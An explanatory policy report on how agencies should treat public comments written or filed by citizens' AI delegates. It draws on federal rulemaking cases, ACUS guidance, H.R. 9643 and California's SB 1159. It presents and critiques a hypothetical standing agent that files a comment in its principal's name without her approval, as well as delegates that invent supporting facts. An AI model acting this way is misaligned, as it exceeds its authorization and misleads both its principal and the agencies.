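# How agencies should treat public comments drafted by citizens' AI delegates

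## Public comments and what an AI delegate changes

A public comment is a written statement that a person or organization sends to a government agency about a rule it has proposed. In the United States, federal agencies must invite and consider comments before they adopt many of their rules, a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The process is almost entirely written, and AI systems now write cheaply and well, so a citizen can have one draft a comment and even send it. Agencies must then decide how to treat a comment that software wrote but that carries a person's name. The answer depends partly on the purpose of comments and partly on what the software did.

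### One rule from notice to final text

Three drawbridges cross the Atlantic Intracoastal Waterway between West Palm Beach and Palm Beach, Florida. Cars have to wait when one opens for a boat, so Palm Beach County and nearby communities asked the Coast Guard, which regulates drawbridge openings, for fewer openings at rush hour.

The Coast Guard began with a trial schedule, asked for comments on it in July 2023, and received 529. On May 20, 2024 it published a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In *Coast Guard accepts public comment on reduced bridge openings*, Kelly told residents that under the plan the bridges would open once an hour on weekdays from 7:30 to 9 a.m. and from 4 to 6 p.m. People had until June 20 to respond on Regulations.gov, the federal comment website. That comment period was fairly typical, since agencies usually allow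 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for a complex rule, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013).

This time 1,153 comments went into the docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule. One came from the Palm Beach Civic Association (2024), which supported the proposal. In November 2024 the Coast Guard published a revised proposal that moved the rush-hour opening of the middle bridge, the Royal Park, from the three-quarter hour to the half-hour. It received five comments during another 30-day comment period.

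The Coast Guard's final rule, *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Atlantic Intracoastal Waterway; West Palm Beach, FL* (2025), includes a reply to each of the five comments. A commuter complained that an opening at a quarter to the hour would keep making him late for work, and the agency replied that its revised proposal had already moved that opening. Another commenter asked for at most one opening an hour all day. The Coast Guard refused because the waterway is the main route for vessels that cannot safely travel offshore and the agency must keep access reasonable. A marine trade association was worried about the annual boat show, and the agency promised it notice and cooperation. The bridges now open once an hour during the weekday rush and twice an hour for most of the rest of the week.

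### What an agency has to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs public comments. Section 553(c) requires an agency to let "interested persons" take part by submitting "written data, views, or arguments" (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The agency must then consider the relevant material and publish the rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose.

Courts created the duty to respond to comments, which the section does not mention. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces it to decisions of the 1960s and 1970s, in which judges reasoned that an agency that leaves serious objections unanswered has not made a reasoned decision. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court restated the duty as a step in the procedure itself, saying that an agency must consider and respond to "significant comments".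 Levin finds the Court's reading hard to reconcile with the statute's text, but reports that hardly anyone in the field objects to it.

A single significant comment can help overturn an agency's decision. In 2018 the Postal Service proposed raising the price of a first-class stamp from 50 to 55 cents, arguing that prices divisible by five are simple and convenient. Its regulator, the Postal Regulatory Commission, received 34 comments. One came from Douglas Carlson, a postal customer who later argued the case in court without a lawyer. He wrote that the law's phrase "simplicity of structure" concerns the whole schedule of rates, not the price of one stamp, and that most people buy stamps by card and in multiples of five anyway. The Commission mentioned his disagreement but did not resolve it, and approved the increase. In *Carlson v. Postal Regulatory Commission* (2019), the D.C. Circuit struck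 down the increase because the Commission had not adequately explained it and had failed to answer comments that challenged its main rationale. Courts still enforce the duty to answer significant comments. In June 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out part of an Environmental Protection Agency rule on fuel-economy testing because the agency had ignored comments pointing out flaws (opinion on FindLaw).

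What makes a comment "significant" is not entirely clear. Levin reports a common formula, under which a comment must be relevant and raise a point that would require a change in the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies can pass over points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document. But two appeals courts disagreed about whether the Treasury owed a fuller answer to the same land conservancy's comment on a tax regulation. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted an air-pollution plan over an objection the agency had not properly answered. The four dissenters protested that only one comment in a large docket had raised the objection, and had done so ambiguously.

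An agency can answer a comment without conceding the point. The Coast Guard sorted 22 comments largely by topic in *Drawbridge Operation Regulation; Okeechobee Waterway, Stuart, FL* (2025), a rule for a railroad bridge farther up the Florida coast. One commenter wrote that the schedule was costing local businesses money. The Coast Guard replied that the commenter had offered no evidence, although the schedule had been in effect for a year and a half by then. It set aside four other comments as outside the scope of the rule.

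Final rules share wording with public comments more often than the procedure's reputation would suggest. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with the text of proposed and final rules. Where an agency had modified a provision, wording from about 11% of the comments on that provision appeared in the final version. For provisions that the agency had newly added, the figure was 26%. Human checkers agreed with 80% of a sample of these labels. Shared wording does not prove that the comment caused the change, and most provisions that reached the final rule were unaltered (about 80,000, against some 12,000 that agencies modified).

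### Information or opinion

The Office of the Federal Register tells the public that the comment process is "not like a ballot initiative" and that an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments support or oppose it. Consistent with this, the final drawbridge rule contains no tally of comments for and against. The Coast Guard gave the total over all three rounds, 1,687, but only as evidence that people had had ample opportunity to speak.

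The Federalist Society's announcement of a panel discussion, *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, describes a "major disconnect" between a public that tends to treat commenting as a vote and regulators who value comments only for technical information. The disconnect reflects two purposes that the comment procedure can serve.

The first purpose of public comments is to inform the agency. People who live with a rule can tell officials what they have missed. On this account, a tugboat captain who points out an unforeseen problem with a bridge rule contributes far more than the hundredth commuter to write "I support this," who adds almost nothing.

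The second purpose is to let the public express its opinion to unelected officials who are about to bind it, so a hundredth comment making the same point still counts. The statute supports this purpose by inviting "views" as well as data and arguments. *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Corcoran 2023) includes a democratic function among the four it identifies for the procedure. According to Spangher and colleagues, the legal scholar Nina Mendelson wants agencies to take scattered individual comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference. Jonathan Weinberg, another legal scholar, whose work Levin discusses, doubts that rulemaking can deliver this. Much of the work happens in consultations closed to the general public, and officials listen most closely to industry and other experienced participants. Commenters also select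 themselves, so even an honest count of them is a poor measure of what the public thinks.

Someone who reads comments only for information has little reason to ask who wrote a sound argument or whether AI helped, but anyone reading them as opinion needs to know that there is a person behind each comment who holds the view it expresses.

### From spelling correction to a standing agent

"AI help" covers very different things. Dana, a hypothetical nurse, drives over the Royal Park Bridge to a shift that starts at 8:00. She is glad the Coast Guard wants fewer rush-hour openings, but an opening at 7:45 makes her late, and she would like it moved to 7:30.

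With the least help, Dana writes all this herself and software corrects her grammar. Nobody seems likely to object to that.

Or she types notes such as "nurse, shift at 8, late twice last week, 7:45 is the problem, why not 7:30?" An AI system writes up her facts and request as an orderly page, perhaps with the number of the regulation.

She might also type only "support" and leave the system to find reasons. It may well come up with ambulances, fuel and air quality, none of which Dana mentioned. Brookings' 2023 essay *Robotic rulemaking* gave examples of prompts with and without reasons. For a proposed federal rule on fireworks, one prompt asked ChatGPT only for a comment in support, while another added that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets. For a Labor Department proposal, a bare request for several paragraphs of objection produced text comparable to a mass-campaign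 letter, and a request for a supportive comment quickly reversed the position. Brookings' 2018 guide *How to effectively comment on regulations* advises people to explain how a policy would affect their own situation, because simply announcing support or opposition is less persuasive. A system without information about Dana's situation can omit that explanation or invent one.

In the most extreme case, Dana does nothing in May 2024. Months earlier, she told an AI agent to look after her interests as a commuter. The agent monitors the Federal Register, finds the bridge docket, infers her position from her calendar and old messages, and files a comment in her name before the deadline. She may hear about it afterwards.

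An **AI delegate** is an AI system that drafts, and may also send, a comment on behalf of a particular person, called its **principal**. The grammar checker is not a delegate, because Dana did the drafting. The other three are delegates, though the second and the last differ enormously.

### Authorship, authorization and fidelity

Arguments about AI-written comments often confuse three separate things. **Authorship** is who or what wrote the text. **Authorization** is the principal's agreement to have a comment filed in their name. **Fidelity** is how closely the comment matches what the principal thinks, with nothing important added, dropped or changed. A comment can lack any one of these and still have the other two.

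Suppose the delegate writes a page from Dana's notes, and she reads it, finds that it says just what she means, and files it. The comment meets the standards of authorization and fidelity, but it lacks human authorship.

Suppose instead that Dana emails a commuters' group about the 7:45 opening, and the group files her email with the Coast Guard under her name without asking her. She wrote all of it and believes what it says, but she never agreed to put it in a federal docket, where her employer might read it.

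Dana could also write and file her own comment without software and, in her hurry, ask for openings at "quarter past" when she means half past. The comment would misstate her view even though she wrote and sent it herself, so a comment can be unfaithful to its author even when no AI is involved.

Delegates make it much easier, though, for someone to authorize a comment that misstates her view. Dana types "support", and her delegate drafts a comment asking for hourly openings all day. She skims it and presses send. She has authorized the comment, at least in form, but it makes the request that the Coast Guard rejected as contrary to the needs of navigation. Her real point about 7:45 is nowhere in the docket, so the agency can't respond to it.

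Authorization also comes in degrees. A citizen may approve the finished text of a comment, approve only the position it takes, or have given the delegate an instruction months before the proposal existed. People dispute whether such an instruction counts as agreement.

### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Agencies had trouble with unusual comments well before ordinary people had AI delegates. *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a research report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that studies how agencies work, sorted the trouble into three classes. The federal recommendation of the same year also addressed these classes.

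A **mass comment campaign** is an organized effort that produces many identical or nearly identical comments, typically because a group gives its supporters a text to send. A **computer-generated comment** is one whose substance came from software, not a person. A **falsely attributed comment** appears under the name of someone who did not submit it or agree to it; *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) calls such comments "malattributed". The report recounts that all three raised concerns in the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proceeding on net neutrality. That is perhaps why people so often discuss them together, but they are different problems. For example, a form letter that a real supporter knowingly signs is neither fake nor automated.

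A delegate's comment can land almost anywhere among them:

| What happens | Mass campaign | Computer-generated | Falsely attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delegate writes from Dana's notes; she reads the text and files it | No | No | No |
| Dana types "support", the delegate supplies the reasons, she files the result | No | Yes | No |
| Dana has her delegate sign and send a commuters' group's form letter | Yes | No | No |
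| The delegate writes from Dana's notes and files before she has agreed to anything | No | No | Yes |
| A lobbying firm has software write near-identical comments and files them under thousands of names, Dana's included, without asking | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. The first "No" under "computer-generated" is there because Dana supplied the substance; judging by the wording instead would make it "Yes". The mass category is also becoming harder to apply because its definition depends on near-identical text. If a group gives 5,000 members a tool that writes each of them a differently worded comment making the same argument, the comments no longer look alike, even though the campaign is just as organized. Brookings anticipated this in 2023 and warned that it would strain the software agencies use to group similar comments.

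The standing agent fits worst. Its comment is computer-generated by any definition. Whether it is also falsely attributed depends on whether Dana's old instruction amounted to agreement, and a Coast Guard official reading the docket could not tell that from the text. Agencies struggle even to tell whether software wrote a comment, as the Administrative Conference of the United States acknowledged in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

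## The view that only the content of a comment should matter

Some people think an agency should judge a comment by its facts and arguments and ignore who or what wrote it. This is the natural position for anyone who sees comments mainly as information.

Douglas Carlson's comment on the price of stamps illustrates the appeal of this view. If an AI system had come up with the objection and Carlson had merely pasted it into a letter, the objection would have been just as good.

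### The case for ignoring authorship

Federal law offers considerable support for this view. The Administrative Procedure Act tells agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, which refers to their content. Courts also look at content when deciding whether a comment is significant. An agency that ignored a significant point because software had drafted it would risk losing in court, as the Postal Regulatory Commission lost to Carlson after failing to address his comments. However, the Act invites "interested persons" to comment, and opponents of AI-written comments can base an argument on that phrase.

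Reeve Bull of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) explained in Federal News Network's *Agencies are looking for effective ways to deal with mass comments* that courts will uphold an agency's original choice if the agency considered the comment and gave a reasoned explanation. So an agency may need to write no more than a paragraph in the final rule to answer a good AI-written objection.

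Agencies already accept comments that the named commenter did not write. Well-funded companies typically hire attorneys to draft theirs, and the views still count as the companies' own. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson made this point in a separate statement on ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (Recommendation 2021-1, 2021). Mendelson was defending people who sign letters written by advocacy groups, but the same reasoning applies to people whose AI delegates draft their comments.

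A comment can be useful even with no person behind it. Danielle Schulkin, an ACUS attorney, recalls in The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* that some participants in the 2021 project saw a use for bots that find "typos, broken links, and incorrect legal citations in proposed rules". If a proposed rule cites the wrong section of a statute, the agency benefits from learning about the error from any source.

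Officials who attend to content are also less likely to be misled by inflated totals, since an inflated total has no bearing on whether a comment's argument is right. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities it represented, and the site added whatever number they entered to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants that had received about 164,000.

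Under this view, an ordinary person's comment can count for nothing. Richard Pierce, who also filed a statement on the 2021 recommendation, wrote that helpful comments are "rich in data and analysis" and that bare declarations of support or opposition have no value to an agency's decision. By that standard, the word "support" from Dana, the nurse who drives over the Royal Park Bridge, is worthless whether she or her delegate types it. Someone who cares only about content can still be wary of AI delegates. Pierce wanted ACUS to consider discouraging computer-generated comments, and he feared that the "noise" of mass campaigns would hide the comments that contain evidence.

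*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, the *Administrative Law Review* article that grew out of the study behind the recommendation, takes a more relaxed view. It concludes that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time". The researchers knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm to particular rules or to the system as a whole, though they thought agencies should adopt better tools to reduce the costs. In the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality proceeding, only about six percent of the almost 22 million comments received by the official close were unique, but an official who reads only for content would still have roughly 1.3 million texts to read.

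The researchers based their conclusion partly on 2020 interviews with staff at four rulemaking agencies and at the General Services Administration, which runs Regulations.gov. They did not intend the interviews as a representative sample. The interviews also took place two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they are weak evidence about AI delegates that can write a new comment for each person they represent.

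### What ACUS advised in 2021

Some of the practical advice in ACUS's Recommendation 2021-1 fits the content-only view well. But ACUS explicitly left open how much weight agencies should give to any type of comment, or to the number of comments on one side, and it suggested that computer-generated comments would probably have limited, or at least different, informational value. None of the recommendation's 17 provisions is binding.

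ACUS's provisions 1 to 4 cover mass comments. ACUS asked GSA to provide a common deduplication tool, which groups identical or similar comments so that staff read each text once. It suggested that agencies welcome a single comment with many signatures in place of many copies. Agencies might also post one representative example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ, if they explain what they left out and how people can check that their own comment arrived. Any total an agency reports should include the copies it did not post.

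Most of this works for AI delegates. The joint comment may suit them especially well, since a delegate could add its principal's name to an existing text that the principal agrees with, which would leave the agency less to read. Deduplication is less certain to work, even with the tools ACUS wanted for grouping "substantively identical" comments as well as identical ones, because delegates can easily vary their wording.

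**Computer-generated comments (provisions 5 to 7).** Where feasible, agencies should flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, or display or store them separately, and note in the docket that they did so. Agencies with their own comment websites should consider a tool such as reCAPTCHA, a test meant to let people through and block automated programs, and Regulations.gov should keep the one it has. When an agency publishes a final rule, it should identify any comments it relied on that it knows are computer-generated, and say whether it removed any others from the docket.

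The advice about final rules makes sense only if an agency may rely on a computer-generated comment, as the content-only view requires. Storing such comments separately is harder to reconcile with that view, because a good argument could end up where few people look.

The reCAPTCHA advice assumes that a human will submit the comment. The test checks whoever is filling in the form, and ACUS distinguished it from tools that make commenters prove their identity, so someone who types in a stranger's name by hand passes. Dana also passes if she copies her delegate's text into the form herself, but a working test blocks the same text if she approves it and tells the delegate to file it.

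However, Regulations.gov also lets organizations submit comments in bulk through its application programming interface, which lets other computer systems communicate with it. ACUS approved of this because it helps agencies manage comments from identifiable entities that send many of them. The federal system therefore already lets software deliver comments when a known organization is responsible, and an agency could in principle treat delegates the same way.

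Under provisions 8 to 10, agencies should let people report comments that carry their names but that they did not submit, even after the comment deadline, and ask the agency to anonymize or remove them. An agency that flags or removes such a comment should note this in the docket and may notify the person named. If it relies on a comment it knows is falsely attributed, it should put an anonymized version in the docket and say in the final rule that it relied on the comment.

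Here ACUS treated a comment's argument almost entirely separately from the name on it. An agency can remove Dana's name from a comment she never agreed to and still use its point about the 7:45 opening. The reporting procedure would also help a principal whose standing agent filed something without her knowledge, once she found out about it. It offers less to someone who authorized a comment and later sees that it misstates her view, because none of the 17 provisions sets up a way to correct a comment.

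In provisions 11 to 17, ACUS recommended that agencies publish their policies on posting and using all three classes of comment. It also recommended that they provide materials explaining which responses would be most useful, and ask specific questions in the notice of a proposed rule when they know what information they need. Finally, it advised agencies to follow new technology, share what they learn and train their staff.

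Delegates may make better use of these policies than people do, because few commuters will read an agency's comment policy, while software can read it every time. Suppose the Coast Guard's notice had asked which opening times make people late for work. A good delegate could ask Dana this before drafting the comment, and would then have less reason to make up details about ambulances.

### From advice to a bill in Congress

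In November 2024 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that oversees federal regulation, issued a statement on the same three classes of comment. Its administrator, Richard Revesz, acknowledged that generative AI might help someone new to the process draft a comment. He was more worried that large numbers of computer-generated comments could create "operational challenges" for agencies. The office was working with GSA on further checks when comments are submitted, and it had set up a working group of regulatory staff from many agencies. Revesz did not say that agencies should give an AI-drafted comment less weight.

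Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana went further with H.R. 9643, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 13, 2026. The bill would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, whereas ACUS had only asked agencies to consider such checks on their own sites. Agencies would also have to publicly label mass comments they could reasonably identify. The Office of Management and Budget would write guidance within 240 days, and each agency would have a year to adopt a policy on posting and considering mass and computer-generated comments. Within two years, the Government Accountability Office would report on how to recognize computer-generated comments, how common they are and what effect they have.

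The bill states that nothing in it affects how an agency considers mass comments, but it has no similar provision for computer-generated comments. An agency could perhaps adopt a policy of giving computer-generated comments less attention, but the Administrative Procedure Act would still require it to consider relevant matter, so ignoring them altogether would be legally risky.

Higgins told colleagues that many of the repetitive comments that prompted the bill had come from false profiles, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). But the bill has no provision on false attribution. Its check would probably stop a delegate from filing a comment its principal had approved word for word, while a person who entered false names by hand would pass.

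The original bill let agencies post a single sample of a mass comment with the number of copies. The committee's chairman, James Comer, dropped that option in an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026) and kept the human check. On July 22 the committee voted 24 to 19 to report an amended bill to the House, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favor and Democrats against, according to Legis1.

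ACUS, Revesz and the bill define computer-generated comments somewhat differently. ACUS's definition covers comments whose substantive content was generated by software rather than people. Revesz included comments that a tool generates "in part or in full". The bill covers comments whose substance was "primarily" generated by software. Suppose Dana's delegate writes a page from her notes about the 8:00 shift and the 7:45 opening. Revesz's definition covers that page, but the other two probably do not, since the facts and the request are hers. If an agency stores computer-generated comments separately, its choice of definition determines where Dana's comment goes.

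ACUS returned to the subject in April 2026, when it advertised for consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyze and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI tools. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), the consultants will take part in a session of the full membership in December 2027 or June 2028. On October 26, 2026, ACUS then asked the public for comments, and PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) gives December 28 as the deadline.

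Pierce and Mendelson had both asked ACUS in 2021 to take up the question it had left open, though they wanted opposite answers. Pierce hoped it would consider discouraging mass comments, and Mendelson wanted guidance on how to respond to the views of ordinary people. The published description of the new study focuses on how agencies process comments. It does not mention how much weight an AI-written comment should have, so agencies may have to decide that themselves for some time.

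### Invented facts and citations

An AI delegate can make things up. If Dana types only "support", the delegate might cite a nonexistent traffic study as confidently as a real one. An agency that accepts text from any source seems to invite such fabrications.

Defenders of this view reply that a false statement is a defect in the content, so a reader who judges by content has good reason to reject it. Agencies already do this. The Coast Guard did not need to know who drafted the complaint about business losses in Stuart to see that it offered no evidence. People also misremember figures and cite studies they have not read, and a rule that applied only to AI would not address those errors.

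This is a good reply when a comment's content is easy to check. Staff can often find out quickly whether a cited study exists, and they can run the same check on every comment without guessing who wrote it. Erickson's (2026) slides on AI and comment processing list detecting AI-generated comments and citations among the sorting tasks. Checking citations seems more promising than detecting AI-generated comments, because staff can confirm that a study doesn't exist but can only guess from the writing style whether AI wrote a comment.

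However, a delegate can produce a page of plausible claims in seconds, and an official might need an afternoon to check them. An agency can reduce this work by asking commenters for the documents they rely on and setting aside unsupported claims. That rule would also burden human authors, including those who have good information but no documents. Nor would it help the agency check private facts that aren't in any public record, such as whether Dana was late twice last week.

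### The cost of reading unlimited text

Agencies have to consider the comments they receive, and they are receiving many more. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) counted an average of about 46,000 published rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2000 to 2007, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The early figures are less reliable because agencies joined the site gradually, and a few dockets with very large responses account for much of the total. Much of the growth came before AI delegates existed, so the figures don't measure how many comments delegates will add. But delegates remove one limit on the number of comments, which is the time a person needs to write one.

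In another statement on the 2021 recommendation, Randolph May, who filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding over about fifteen years, said the flood of form comments in 2017 often made it "well-nigh impossible" to search the docket for comments with relevant information. Such a flood is a serious problem for someone who values comments only for their content.

Defenders of the view can answer that an agency has to respond to each significant point only once, however many comments repeat it. Ten thousand versions of Dana's complaint about 7:45 need one answer. Revesz cited an agency that used a deduplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones.

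Agencies can also use AI to read comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments into categories and detect sentiment. Sorting by subject is more useful for finding arguments, since a label of "opposes" doesn't include the commenter's reasons. One of Erickson's interviewees was more cautious and used AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" to find where letters discussed a subject, but not to report what the letters said.

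Corcoran counts "the right to be taken seriously" among the functions of the comment procedure, alongside accuracy, democratic legitimacy, and accountability and judicial review. If an agency uses AI to read comments, a commenter may reasonably doubt that a sentiment score amounts to being taken seriously. Courts also expect reasoned decisions from the agency, and an official who has seen only a summary may not notice that the software left out the one important objection.

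Grouping also fails when the points differ in substance. An opponent of a rule could use an AI system to write and file 500 distinct objections. Most might be weak, but someone would have to check, and *Ohio v. EPA* shows how much can depend on a single comment. It helps that agencies are free to pass over speculative or buried points, and they could also limit the length of everyone's comments. Still, these measures do not fully solve the problem for the content-only view, under which an agency has good reason to read every distinct objection even if it has no extra staff to do so.

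### When the value lies in a person's experience

Some comments are worth reading because of who is speaking. Mendelson gives the example of a wheelchair user who explains what a proposed disability regulation would mean in practice. Other examples are residents near a pipeline who write about safety notices and members of a religious group who describe how a rule would interfere with their practices. If software made up the wheelchair user, the comment lacks the firsthand experience that would have made it valuable. ACUS warned in 2021 that false attribution can reduce a comment's informational value, especially if the commenter claims knowledge of a particular situation.

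A defender can reply that the agency is still judging evidence, because testimony is evidence that depends on its source. An official may therefore ask about the source when a claim rests on it. Suppose Dana's delegate writes that an opening at 7:45 holds up people who start work at a nearby hospital at 8:00. The Coast Guard can check the bridge schedule and ask the hospital about its shifts, and the argument holds whether or not Dana exists. If the delegate writes that the bridge made her late twice last week, the Coast Guard needs a real nurse to be making that claim, though she need not have chosen the words.

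I think this reply succeeds, but only by giving up the claim that nothing outside the text matters.

 Authorship can stay irrelevant, while authorization and fidelity become part of assessing the evidence whenever a comment reports someone's experience.

Opinions are a harder case for this view. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned zones on the Great Lakes for live-fire weapons practice. It considered the plan justified and low in risk, but eventually abandoned it. Mendelson argues that if the agency had seriously sought public comment, it would have discovered substantial resistance. Some of that resistance might have been arguments about safety or boating, but much of the useful information would have been that people who lived there did not want the zones.

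ProMarket (2021) made a similar criticism of the ACUS study, arguing that it looked at comments too much from the standpoint of professional agency staff. It argued that a comment from a real person has value even when the person only submits a computer-generated statement of support or opposition. On this view, Dana's "support" has value because she means it, while a better-argued page with nobody behind it does not express the opinion of any member of the public. Someone who reads comments only for information can accept that the page expresses nobody's opinion and still see no reason to give it less attention. The disagreement is about what comments are for, so better checking of facts or sources will not settle it.

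## The view that only people may take part

Anyone who reads comments as public opinion has reason to object when software files them, even if the comments are well argued. California wrote a version of that objection into law with Senate Bill 1159, which State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced in February 2026 and the governor signed on September 30.

### Effort as a sign that people care

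Cabaldon's main argument is that everyone has opinions, but expressing them to the government has always taken some work. If AI reduces that work to zero, he asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?"

Suppose a city plans to close its library on Sundays. Most residents would mildly object if asked. Writing a letter takes an evening, so the thirty people who write are probably the ones who use the library on Sundays, and the council learns something a poll might miss. If AI delegates can write and send a letter at one tap, 3,000 mild objectors may send one too. Each letter is honest and each sender agreed to it, but the council can no longer pick out the thirty. The argument therefore applies even if nobody files a comment under a false name.

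*SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis for the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, which Cabaldon chairs, makes a similar point. The staff wrote that lawmakers designed public comment for a world in which commenting took "time, effort, and human attention", and that the laws assume the hard part is getting people to take part at all.

Still, effort is a crude measure of concern. Giving up an evening is harder for a parent with two jobs than for a retired person, and someone who finds writing difficult may care a great deal and send nothing. The effort needed to comment was also falling long before AI. At a June 2026 hearing transcribed by the news organization CalMatters, Assemblymember Carl DeMaio recalled the preprinted postcards that advocacy groups hand out for people to sign. He said they were worth "exponentially less" to an elected official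 than a heartfelt handwritten letter, but officials accept them anyway.

DeMaio's habit suggests a milder remedy than exclusion, which is to give low-effort comments less weight. This works only when officials can tell how much effort a comment took. They can easily recognize a postcard as low-effort, but a delegate's letter can look as though someone spent an evening writing it.

### Crowding out other people

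A flood of comments can also harm people who had nothing to do with it. Cabaldon represents several cities with fewer than 10,000 residents. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026), he asked colleagues in March to imagine one of those cities receiving 20,000 to 50,000 comments two days before a vote. In his example, perhaps three or four would come from real people, and the staff would have 48 hours to find those comments.

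Four local-government associations supported the bill, among them the League of California Cities and its counterpart for counties. In a joint letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), they warned that automated tools could overwhelm agencies and "crowd out the voices of actual members of the public". They also wrote that AI had made it easier for bad actors to misrepresent public opinion. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic and investment organization, raised the same two concerns.

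Senator Christopher Cabaldon attributes some of these floods to interest groups with money. In his office's *Bill to Stop AI Bots from Flooding Public Comment Moves Forward*, he contrasted real Californians with interest groups that can afford "expensive bot armies". This adds to the argument from effort, because a wealthy group that can't easily make thousands of people care about a rule can pay for thousands of letters.

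Crowding is harder to manage with spoken comments than with written ones, which federal agencies already use software to group. Cabaldon described AI-generated video of nonexistent people who keep reappearing at an online meeting under new names, and a clerk who has to hear 7,200 of them. At two minutes each, that would take ten days without a break.

Requests for public records may be the best case for a limit. A California agency has ten days to decide whether it holds records it must disclose, and someone has to search for them. Staff of the Senate privacy committee estimated that a motivated person might file dozens of requests a year, while an AI agent could file thousands in an afternoon. Michael Silva, the vice mayor of Vacaville, told both hearings that while his city clerk worked through machine-made requests, a journalist would wait for his records and a business owner for a call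 about a permit.

Much of this argument is prediction. The bill's supporters could cite a real campaign from 2025, in which an AI-powered platform sent more than 20,000 emails to Southern California's air pollution agency. But the flooded small city and the 7,200 video speakers were hypothetical.

### Whether a machine could belong to the public

The new law's findings also state that California's participation laws assume participants are people with consciousness, moral agency, "deliberative judgment" and membership in the political community, and that AI systems lack all of these. On this argument, an AI system should not take part even if it submits only one short, excellent comment.

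Allowing only conscious beings to take part would exclude corporations too, although California's public records law counts them as persons. The findings therefore also include "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation". People also don't have to live in a California city to speak at its meetings.

Perhaps the better reason to treat a corporation and a bot differently is that identifiable people run the corporation and can answer for what it files. This is a good reason to exclude an AI system that acts for nobody, but a much weaker reason to exclude an AI delegate, because the person it acts for can answer for the comment.

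### From the first version to Chapter 863

Cabaldon's first version, introduced on February 18, would have added one general section to state law, declaring that "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in six acts do not include AI systems, autonomous agents, robots or other nonhuman entities. The six acts covered public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review, campaign finance and lobbying, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1159* (2026). This version had no exception for people who use AI to write their own comments.

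In March the Senate Judiciary Committee had Cabaldon amend each act separately, for technical reasons. He also added a sentence to prevent anyone from inferring that AI systems count as persons under California's other laws. The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 on May 4. By June 9 the bill no longer covered the campaign and lobbying act, but it covered legislative records and coastal planning, and it let agencies use a tool to detect AI.

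The most important changes came on June 23, at a hearing of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee staff's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) pointed out that no agency was treating AI systems as people anyway, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The staff proposed protecting people who use AI for their own participation and outlawing the use of AI to fake a person's participation. Cabaldon accepted both amendments, along with a change to the wording about detection tools.

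Nobody voted against the bill at any stage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on August 13, and a week later the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0. The governor signed it, and it became Chapter 863 of the Statutes of 2026.

SB 1159 takes effect on January 1, 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), which reproduces the final text, notes that most California bills take effect on January 1 of the following year unless they contain an urgency clause or their own starting date, and SB 1159 has neither. The bill governs state and local bodies in California, so it does not affect what the Coast Guard does with a comment from Dana's delegate.

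### What the law provides

The first part of the bill defines AI systems, autonomous agents and robots as not being a "person", an "interested person" or a "member of the public" under the laws it amends. An agency therefore doesn't have to treat a comment from an AI system acting on its own as a comment from the public. Cabaldon told senators in March that there was "nothing to enforce" in the bill as it then stood, because it only relieved agencies of a duty. The final text doesn't forbid an agency from reading a bot's comment and using it to correct a wrong citation.

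The second part protects people who use AI. A natural person, meaning a human rather than a company, may use AI, autonomous agents or robots to "facilitate the person's own engagement" with an agency. The volume and frequency must be "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", but the law sets no numerical limit. It has no matching protection for businesses and associations, although several of the amended acts count them as persons and many of them surely use AI to draft comments.

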